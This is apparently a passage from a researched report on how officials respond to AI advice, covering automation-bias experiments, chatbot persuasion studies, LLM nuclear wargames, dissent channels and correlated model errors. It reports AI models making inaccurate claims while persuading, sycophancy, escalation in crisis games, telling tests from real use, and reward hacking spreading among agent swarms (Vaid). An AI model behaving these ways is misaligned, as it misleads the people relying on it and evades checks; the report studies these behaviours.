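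The cadets' better resistance to wrong advice is a firmer result, though military training is not the only possible reason for it. In the untimed practice rounds, cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference in resistance remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differ in other ways. The public answered in 2022, when people had less experience with AI tools. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, are in their early twenties, and are far from being senior officials.

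### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but leave decisions on the claims to government staff. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a pensioner could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. One group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

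| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53-73% | 57% |
| 80-93% | 73% |
| 96-100% | 76% |

In an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even the weakest ones helped. But wrong suggestions also caused mistakes that caseworkers would not have made alone. The researchers had wrong suggestions for 35 of the questions, most of which were hard. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion, and about 20% with a wrong one.

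A real chatbot, built by the company Nava for caseworkers in Los Angeles, got 85% of the study's questions right. The table shows what would happen on 100 questions like those 35 if a chatbot with that accuracy had the average effects above.

| Chatbot's suggestion | Questions | Caseworkers right without it | Caseworkers right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 32 | 62 |
| Wrong | 15 | 6 | 3 |
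| All | 100 | 38 | 65 |

With the chatbot, caseworkers get 27 more answers right overall, but they get about three wrong that they would otherwise have got right. A manager who sees only the average will not notice those three errors, although each could mean that a family doesn't receive money it is owed.

AI advice is riskier on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers answered correctly without help. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these questions by about two-thirds. If a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy from 75% to 25%, it takes away 50 points, while a correct one can add at most 25. A chatbot would then have to be right at least two-thirds of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. The size of the drop is uncertain because the result comes from only four easy questions, but it suggests that staff should consult an AI adviser mainly about what they don't know.

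Caseworkers also left much of the help from good chatbots unused. They could have answered every question correctly by copying a perfect chatbot, but they got only 65% of the hard questions right with its help. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" because, beyond a certain point, a better chatbot did not improve their answers much.

Caseworkers probably accepted bad suggestions and ignored good ones because they could not tell them apart. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero, at 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. A general warning to be sceptical would therefore recover some of the three lost answers but lose some of the 30 gained. The researchers suggest showing the exact passage of the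 policy manual with each suggestion so that caseworkers can check it, and are testing whether this improves accuracy.

More than a third of the caseworkers failed a test of careful reading. The main results include them, reasonably, because real caseworkers get distracted too. In one respect the task was easier than it would be in an office, since caseworkers did not have to think of a good question to ask the chatbot.

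### Machines compared with human experts

A stronger form of automation bias is trusting a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022).

Participants in one experiment played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe.

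| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,509 citizens, 2020 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference among citizens is small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias. This is good evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines, but it may not apply to a minister who has read only an AI summary. Most participants ignored the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants, because they had a colleague's written judgement to weigh against it, which the minister would lack.

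Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one, so they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. This effect was at least as large when the scores came from the consultants as when they came from the algorithm. The evidence is weak, because the difference is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned but would not be in the more usual two-sided test.

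The pattern reversed among civil servants, who dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname 5.0% of the time and the one with the Dutch surname 8.3%. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal at the tax authority. The authority had flagged childcare benefit claims with an algorithm that used nationality as a factor, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The scandal probably explains much of the civil servants' distrust of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was not statistically significant (6.9% and 8.8%). The experiment cannot show whether this caution lasted.

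If people do accept advice more readily when it fits their beliefs, sycophancy becomes a bigger problem. A chatbot that adapts its answer to the politician asking, as in AlgorithmWatch's tests, gives the kind of advice that the politician is least likely to question.

### Specialists with ten seconds

Many claims about AI in a crisis assume that people rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 specialists in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

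An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), a specialist who had been correct without AI switched to an incorrect estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the AI.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
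| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19 | 28 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (copied it) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The researchers had expected the countdown to make such mistakes more common, and it did not. But with only 19 mistakes in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in how often they happened. The specialists did rely on the AI more when they were short of time, and the mistakes they made were larger. The rise in reliance is the best supported finding, because it draws on nearly all the estimates and is statistically significant.

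The AI reduced the specialists' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12 without the countdown and from 15 to 12 with it. But it moved 38 answers from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, and only 29 the other way. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still lead to more wrong decisions when those decisions depend on a threshold. Governments face many such thresholds, including fiscal rules that a forecast shows them either meeting or missing.

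No group judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 mistakes may have come from ordinary inconsistency between two viewings.

Earlier research does not settle the effect of time pressure either. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people under time pressure depended more on automation and another in which they depended on it less. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. In a government crisis, a minister may have an hour instead of ten seconds, but has probably never seen a problem quite like it before. Most of these specialists had more than 15 years of practice, and the more experienced ones relied on the AI less.

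### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the experiments so far, participants saw the advice once and could accept or reject it, whereas a chatbot can also answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructed 19 language models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

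The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In one comparison, GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more through conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. The researchers tried several methods, such as telling the model what the person thought and why. Larger models were more persuasive, but further training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equally large differed by 3.5 points.

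The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models became less accurate as they made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 16 points, using 22 claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims, or six or seven per conversation, would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

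The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. A model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People taking advice still receive the false claims, whether or not those claims are what persuades them.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The 2025 experiments did not show whether a chatbot could persuade people better than a skilled human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many members of the team had also worked on the 2025 experiments, so this follow-up is not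 an independent replication.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the debaters were as persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, as in the earlier study, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

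Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. This decline is reassuring for an election campaign in which voters talk to a chatbot once, months before they vote, but less so for a minister who consults one and decides within the hour, while the effect is still near its peak.

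Neither study tested officials. The participants were paid online volunteers talking to a stranger, and in the 2026 study nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or a machine. A minister who opens a chatbot knows it is a machine, but this may not make the minister much harder to persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, a group that includes many advisers to ministers.

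The researchers also told the models to persuade, which a department would not normally ask a drafting tool to do. However, briefings full of facts persuaded best in these experiments, and officials are likely to ask for them. At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take about three hours. Limiting the number of claims in an AI-written briefing and requiring a source for each would make checking practical and might also remove much of the AI's persuasive advantage.

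### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Bad advice does more damage when the adviser is persuasive. Researchers have studied how language models handle a crisis mostly by having them play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

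Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. The models escalated to nuclear weapons despite the taboo that has made human leaders reluctant to use them, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying.

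Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. In games against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every time without a time limit but won 75% of the time with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a time limit but only a third with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A defence ministry that tested an AI adviser only on unhurried problems could therefore misjudge what the adviser would recommend in an emergency.

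These games are a poor basis for forecasts. The models played leaders, so the games do not show what they would advise a leader to do or whether the leader would listen. Every game ended with a winner, which may encourage play that no government would risk. Some of the escalation came from the simulation's rules, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent did not know it was an accident. The sample was also small, with 21 games across seven scenarios, and the companies have since released newer models.

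The models may also have recognised the crisis as fictional. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that treats a scenario as a game might behave more cautiously with a real president, but the game can't show whether it would.

Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Payne also discusses two 2024 studies that are more relevant to AI advice. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, which raised concerns about AI advisers. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Because this study compared models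 with experts, it is better evidence of unusual aggression in models than the nuclear games are, but it tested an older generation of models.

### Ministers and commanders in a crisis

None of these experiments tested a minister, president or senior commander in a real crisis, so every claim about how such people will respond to AI advice requires some extrapolation, and some claims require much more than others.

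| Claim about senior decision-makers in a crisis | Closest evidence | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| They will sometimes follow wrong AI advice that they could have caught | Cadets, caseworkers and pathology specialists all did | Seniority and staff do not prevent it |
| They will trust a machine more than a human expert | Dutch civil servants did the opposite | A crisis, or a better machine, reverses the result |
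| They will rely on AI more when time is short | 28 pathology specialists did, slightly | An hour in a crisis works like a ten-second countdown |
| A chatbot can change their minds | Paid online volunteers changed theirs | Politicians with firm views and advisers of their own respond similarly |
| An AI adviser will make them escalate | Models escalated when playing leaders | Models advise as they play, and leaders follow the advice |

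The first claim extrapolates least from the evidence, because three very different groups made the mistake, including specialists doing a familiar kind of work. Nobody in Payne's games received any advice, so the last claim extrapolates most.

Seniority could make people rely on AI more or less. The experienced specialists in the pathology study relied on it less, but ministers are seldom specialists in the problems they decide on. They may be more like the caseworkers facing hard questions, who gained most from a good chatbot but could not tell whether theirs was good. Ministers also have staff who can check the AI's answers, if the staff see them.

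Organisations can create over-reliance even if no individual is prone to it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standing procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals to resist automation bias would not help in this case, because an officer who follows such a procedure is obeying orders. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams and with mid-career and senior officers. Governments could get more direct evidence by planting a few errors in the AI briefings for their own crisis exercises and counting how many reach the final decision.

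## Dissent channels, human and artificial

An official who spots a mistake in an AI briefing can do something about it only if someone more senior hears the objection. The US State Department has had a formal route for objections to policy, the Dissent Channel, for more than fifty years. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, says that other foreign ministries are often shocked to learn the channel exists. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it well but have some interest in defending it.

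### How the channel works

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the American invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked. President Richard Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signatories, but it did not.

In February 1971 the State Department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement without fear of penalty, but it did not specify who should receive one. Staff at the US consulate in Dhaka used the new right that April, in a telegram urging Washington to intervene against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. American policy did not change, and the Nixon administration soon recalled the head of the consulate, Archer Blood, who had authorised the telegram. The department created the formal dissent channel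 in April 1972, after a group of younger officers complained that nobody had to act on a dissent.

The table summarises the rules in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | American employees of the department and three related agencies, but not contractors or foreign staff |
| For what? | Disagreements about foreign policy that the normal routes cannot convey fully or in time |
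| Who receives the message? | The secretary of state and four other senior officials |
| Who replies? | The director of the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house think tank |
| How quickly? | An acknowledgement within two working days, and a full reply normally within 30 to 60 working days |
| What protects the author? | Confidentiality, a ban on negative comments in performance reviews, and discipline for anyone who retaliates |

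An ambassador must promptly send an embassy's dissent message even if the ambassador disagrees with it. The rules guarantee that the message reaches the secretary's office and gets an answer, but they don't require anyone to change a policy or formally reaffirm it. A British official's objection to spending is stronger in this respect, because the minister can proceed only by giving a written order. The dissent channel is also based on the secretary's general power to manage the department, so a secretary could rewrite its rules.

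Diplomats use the Dissent Channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. Two recent messages had unusually many signatures. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go", as quoted in *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by POGO, a group that monitors the government. Trump replaced the ban within weeks because courts had blocked it.

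Berndt and Holzer say that messages have led to policy reviews, changed timetables and brought new people into discussions. Outsiders can't easily check this because the recent messages are still classified. An earlier article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) is less admiring and argues that the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the channel as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence.

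### Kabul, July 2021

On 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, about 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a message through the dissent channel. Fox News reported that it warned of rapid territorial gains by the Taliban. The *Wall Street Journal*, which revealed the message that August, wrote that it also predicted the collapse of the Afghan forces and urged a faster evacuation. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, 33 days after the message.

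The channel's normal timetable was too slow in this case. Thirty working days from 13 July would have ended on 24 August, nine days after the Taliban took the capital. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, did reply, but the department let members of Congress read the message and his answer only in private.

Salman Ahmed, who received the message as director of policy planning, described its effects to congressional staff in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024). His office had hardly worked on Afghanistan before, and no one on his staff covered the country full time. After the message arrived, Ahmed asked for briefings on the talks with the Taliban, and his office quickly began to study the legal and political consequences of a Taliban takeover. But he said events in Afghanistan were drawing more people into the work anyway. The details of the message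 were left for a classified session.

Later inquiries split along party lines. The committee's Republican majority concluded that senior officials had been "willfully blind to warnings", including the one from Kabul, according to National Review. Democrats replied in a 59-page memorandum, calling the report a "predetermined, partisan narrative" (NTD's *Republicans, Democrats on House Foreign Affairs Panel Issue Dueling Afghanistan Withdrawal Reports*). *US Military Warnings of Dire Situation in Afghanistan During Withdrawal Ignored* (2024) reports that the State Department denied failing to plan for an evacuation and pointed to earlier working-level talks with the Pentagon.

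"Willfully blind" seems too strong for this message, since Blinken answered it and an office that had not been actively involved started working on the problem. But the message probably achieved little else. On 14 July, one day after the message, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, so it must have planned them earlier. The embassy staff were right about the danger, but they would probably have needed to write in the spring to change the outcome.

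### The channel since 2025

In March 2025 more than 700 diplomats and officials signed a message against the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The State Department absorbed what was left of the agency that July. The diplomats' union gave the message's ten lead authors an award, and according to its magazine, they prompted inquiries in Congress. One of them, Eric Burkett, was proud to have spoken up "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had publicly denied the message existed (The Foreign Service Journal (2026)).

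The channel's confidentiality protects senders from reprisals, but if Capellán is right, it also makes their messages easier to deny, and then the channel does not even establish that a leader received a warning.

The channel still formally exists. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter revised in April, says that staff may use it "without fear of pressure or penalty". However, the manual's entries for the two bodies that the 1998 rules put in charge of managing and monitoring the channel have been blank since April 2025. *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025) marks both bodies as under review, along with most of the other offices in that chapter, so the blanks may reflect a general reorganisation.

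A promise of protection works only if staff believe it. *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*, from the diplomats' union AFSA, reports that nearly a third of those surveyed in 2025 had reconsidered their career plans, and fear of retaliation was one of the reasons they gave. John Dinkelman, the union's president, told Lawfare that such fear is "going to close people down". There are also fewer experienced people left to dissent. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* puts the number of senior career diplomats at 725 in October 2026, down from about 1,200 in January 2025. Berndt and Holzer's annual average stops in 2017, so it is unclear whether diplomats now use the channel less.

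### Israel's devil's advocates

The Dissent Channel depends on someone volunteering to disagree, whereas Israel's military intelligence directorate has a small unit of officers whose job is to disagree. The directorate set up the unit after the October 1973 war, when its analysts had insisted until almost the last moment that Egypt and Syria would not attack. The unit is permanent, unlike Team B, the panel that challenged the CIA once in 1976.

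Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers criticise the analysts' reports and write papers arguing the opposite. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that nobody else thinks likely. They send their papers directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise can't block the papers.

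The unit did not prevent another surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israeli press reports say that its head had written in September that Hamas might soon start a conflict, contrary to the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. The reports do not make clear how specific those warnings were. A general can do much less with a paper that says a conflict is possible than with one that describes thousands of fighters crossing the border.

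The *New York Times* reported a more specific warning from an ordinary analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit. In July 2023, the analyst noticed that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel praised the work but dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative". The analyst objected in writing, without effect.

Permanent dissenters lose credibility because their job is to argue against a consensus that is usually right, so their readers get used to setting the papers aside. A message from 23 embassy staff is harder to dismiss because they chose to write it and risked their careers. A leader who must read both may still act on neither, but can't then claim ignorance. Reading a dissent also occasionally brings in someone with a fresh view, as it did with Ahmed's office.

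### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, an American political scientist, wanted disagreement built into the decision itself. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George argued that a president should hear the rival positions argued in front of him by people who hold them. He set three conditions:

1. No side should have a large advantage in influence, competence, information, staff or bargaining skill.
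2. The president or a senior aide has to supervise the process, and help a side that is too weak to make its case.
3. There must be enough time for debate, so that advocates can answer one another.

Suppose the Defense Department wants to bomb a weapons factory and the State Department wants to negotiate. If only the Defense Department has recent satellite images, the president will hear a well-supported case for bombing and a vague one for negotiating. The manager's job is to get the images to the diplomats, find them an analyst, and postpone the meeting if they have had a day to prepare and the Defense Department has had a month.

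By this standard, the Downing Street meeting of September 2020 was good on the science, but nobody arranged the same test for the economic case. The Pentagon's September 2002 briefing on Iraq failed on nearly every count, because the CIA did not know it was happening.

The obvious objection is delay. George made time a condition of the method, and a government in a crisis lacks it. The method also needs a neutral manager, but the natural candidate, the national security adviser, usually has strong opinions and the office nearest the president's. George recognised this conflict of roles. Including more people in the debate also increases the risk of leaks.

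Disagreement can also become a performance. Officials can place the option they want between two that nobody would accept, or everyone can get used to the dissenter. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that his colleagues had turned George Ball, the most senior critic of the Vietnam War, into an official devil's advocate. Ball felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had listened, but the war continued.

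Experiments give some support to this worry. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really disagreed with a group to people told to disagree, and found that the real dissenters prompted more original thinking. Staged dissent still seems better than none. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

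### How an official could challenge AI advice

The Dissent Channel is for disagreements about policy. An official who disagrees with an AI summary has a smaller problem, but one that may come up every week. The official needs a person to complain to, because arguing with the chatbot won't settle the disagreement. Špecián (2024) notes in *Machine Advisors* that a model may defend a false claim ingeniously and suggest that the user is mistaken. A sycophantic model may instead give way to a user who is wrong.

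That person should be identified by name and have the power to block use of the output. At Minab, the 2019 note that the site had changed never reached the people choosing targets.

The official also needs to see the prompt and the sources. Say an asylum official notices that a summary leaves out a death threat. The model may have missed the threat, the department may have instructed it to leave out such details, or the page containing the threat may never have been loaded. Each fault has a different remedy, and the official can't tell from the summary alone which one occurred.

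Finally, someone should have to reply to an objection before the decision takes effect. Thirty working days may suit a dispute over Syria policy, but that is too long for an asylum claim due for decision on Friday. There could also be far more objections. If officials objected to 1% of the summaries in the Home Office's estimated 70,000 asylum cases over four months, someone would have to answer about 175 objections a month, while the secretary of state's office gets about nine dissents a year. A specialist team would have to handle most of them and report only recurring problems upwards, such as summaries that omit threats.

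The State Department's rule on performance reviews would be worth copying. An official with a weekly target loses time by questioning a summary, so a manager who counts cases could punish dissent without meaning to.

### AI models as dissenters

Governments could also use AI to produce the disagreement. Špecián, a philosopher in Prague, considers whether language models could replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Models are available immediately, can answer any number of follow-up questions, and can explain several disciplines in plain language. Špecián is less concerned about invented facts than about values, because any adviser must choose what to emphasise, and a model may impose priorities that the members don't share. Debate and voting already partly protect assemblies from bad human advice. He suggests that models also debate each other and write dissenting opinions,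 as judges do.

Špecián did not test this conceptual argument, and he deliberately left out combinations of human and AI advisers, the arrangement most governments have. But other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the answers.

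| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because a single chatbot can be persuasive, and an opponent has a reason to point out its false claims. But the set-up helped the judges, since one of the two answers was always correct and software marked which quotations came from the story. A minister choosing between two pandemic policies has neither advantage, although a department could check the quotations.

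Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions with a recommendation from an AI system while a language model played the critic. The four versions of the critic differed in whether they argued against the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, and in whether they took part in the conversation. Critics that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. They usually added little to the workload people reported.

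An AI critic has no career at stake, so its dissent is always staged and doesn't show that a person was worried enough to take a risk. An AI critic is probably most useful for finding weak points that officials then check, and least useful for judging how serious a problem is.

### Are several models several opinions?

When five models give a minister the same answer, the value of their agreement depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. If each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the minister follows the majority, the minister will be wrong on about 0.9% of questions if the models' errors are independent, but on 10% if all five err on the same questions.

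| How the models' errors are related | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% |
| On 5% of questions all five err together, and their other errors are independent | 5.1% |
| All errors shared | 10% |

In the middle case, the panel is still better than one model, but it makes almost six times as many mistakes as an independent panel would.

Real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies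 had built them, possibly because they learn from much of the same text.

Buying AI models from several suppliers helps, but less than it appears to. It may also help less as models improve, because the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones they all make. Before relying on a panel of models, a department could measure this by testing them on old cases with known answers and counting how often they get the same cases wrong.

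Models can also influence one another once they share a conversation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated on a task when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

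This is only indirect evidence about advice. Cheating gives an agent an easier way to complete its task, whereas an adviser gains nothing obvious by copying another adviser's view on tariffs. An agent that copies a cheat may also have learned what the rules allow in practice, without being persuaded of anything false. Still, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on what they saw other agents do, so it would be rash to assume that other agents don't influence their opinions.

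Models that debate read each other's arguments, so their answers are no longer independent. A department can get some of the benefits of both debate and independence by collecting separate answers first. Each model answers the same question with the same evidence, without seeing the others' answers, and an official saves the results. The models then criticise one another's answers. If four of five models abandon their first answers after reading the fifth's, the official can ask what new evidence prompted the change, and be suspicious if there was none.

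## Records of advice, from ministerial directions to chatbot prompts

If an official asks five AI models the same question and four later change their answers, the official can tell only if someone saved the first answers. Judging human advice afterwards also requires a record, and governments keep such records very unevenly. Britain's ministerial direction is one of the better arrangements, though it applies only to spending.

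### How a minister overrules an official on paper

An accounting officer asks for a ministerial direction when a proposal fails the test of regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility and the minister still wants to go ahead. Before asking, the officer looks for changes that would make the proposal pass. The request must specify which test the proposal fails. If the minister gives the direction, HM Treasury requires the officer to follow it "without further ado".

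The officer normally publishes both letters and promptly sends them to the auditors, the Treasury and the relevant committees of MPs. If the public interest requires secrecy, these bodies still receive the papers and are told when the officer expects to publish. The order doesn't change the officer's judgement of the proposal, and the officer should keep trying to bring the policy up to standard. These details come from the 2025 edition of *Managing Public Money*, which HM Treasury updated in 2026.

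### The Rwanda scheme, April 2022

In 2022 Priti Patel, the home secretary, wanted to send some people who had claimed asylum in Britain to Rwanda, which would decide their claims. She expected this to deter others from crossing the Channel in small boats. Dunton (2022) put the cost at £120 million in *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*.

Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's accounting officer, wrote to Patel on 13 April that he was satisfied the scheme was regular, proper and feasible, but not that it was good value (*Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*, 2022). The government was spending about £4.7 million a day on hotels for migrants, so the potential savings were large, but they depended on the scheme deterring people. Rycroft did not believe anyone could get enough evidence to show that it would, though he added that the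 scheme might still work.

Patel replied the same day. In *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)* (2022), she accepted that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start. But she thought it "imprudent" to let the lack of modelling delay a policy she believed would save lives, and she saw a credible case for long-term savings. She ordered Rycroft to proceed immediately. The department published both letters three days later.

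Anyone can therefore read what the official doubted, how sure he was, and why the minister overruled him. The exchange was civil, and Rycroft called it "entirely appropriate" for Patel to make the judgement.

The record also helped people trace the spending. In December 2023 Rycroft (2023) told two parliamentary committees that the direction covered a £100 million payment made that April and another £50 million expected in 2024-25. But neither original letter gave the scheme's cost, so they did not show how much spending Patel had authorised.

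The Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful because they risked being returned to the countries they had fled. Rycroft's letter had not raised this problem. A new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 before anyone had gone to Rwanda against their will, so the deterrent effect he and Patel had disagreed about was never properly tested.

### How often ministers give directions

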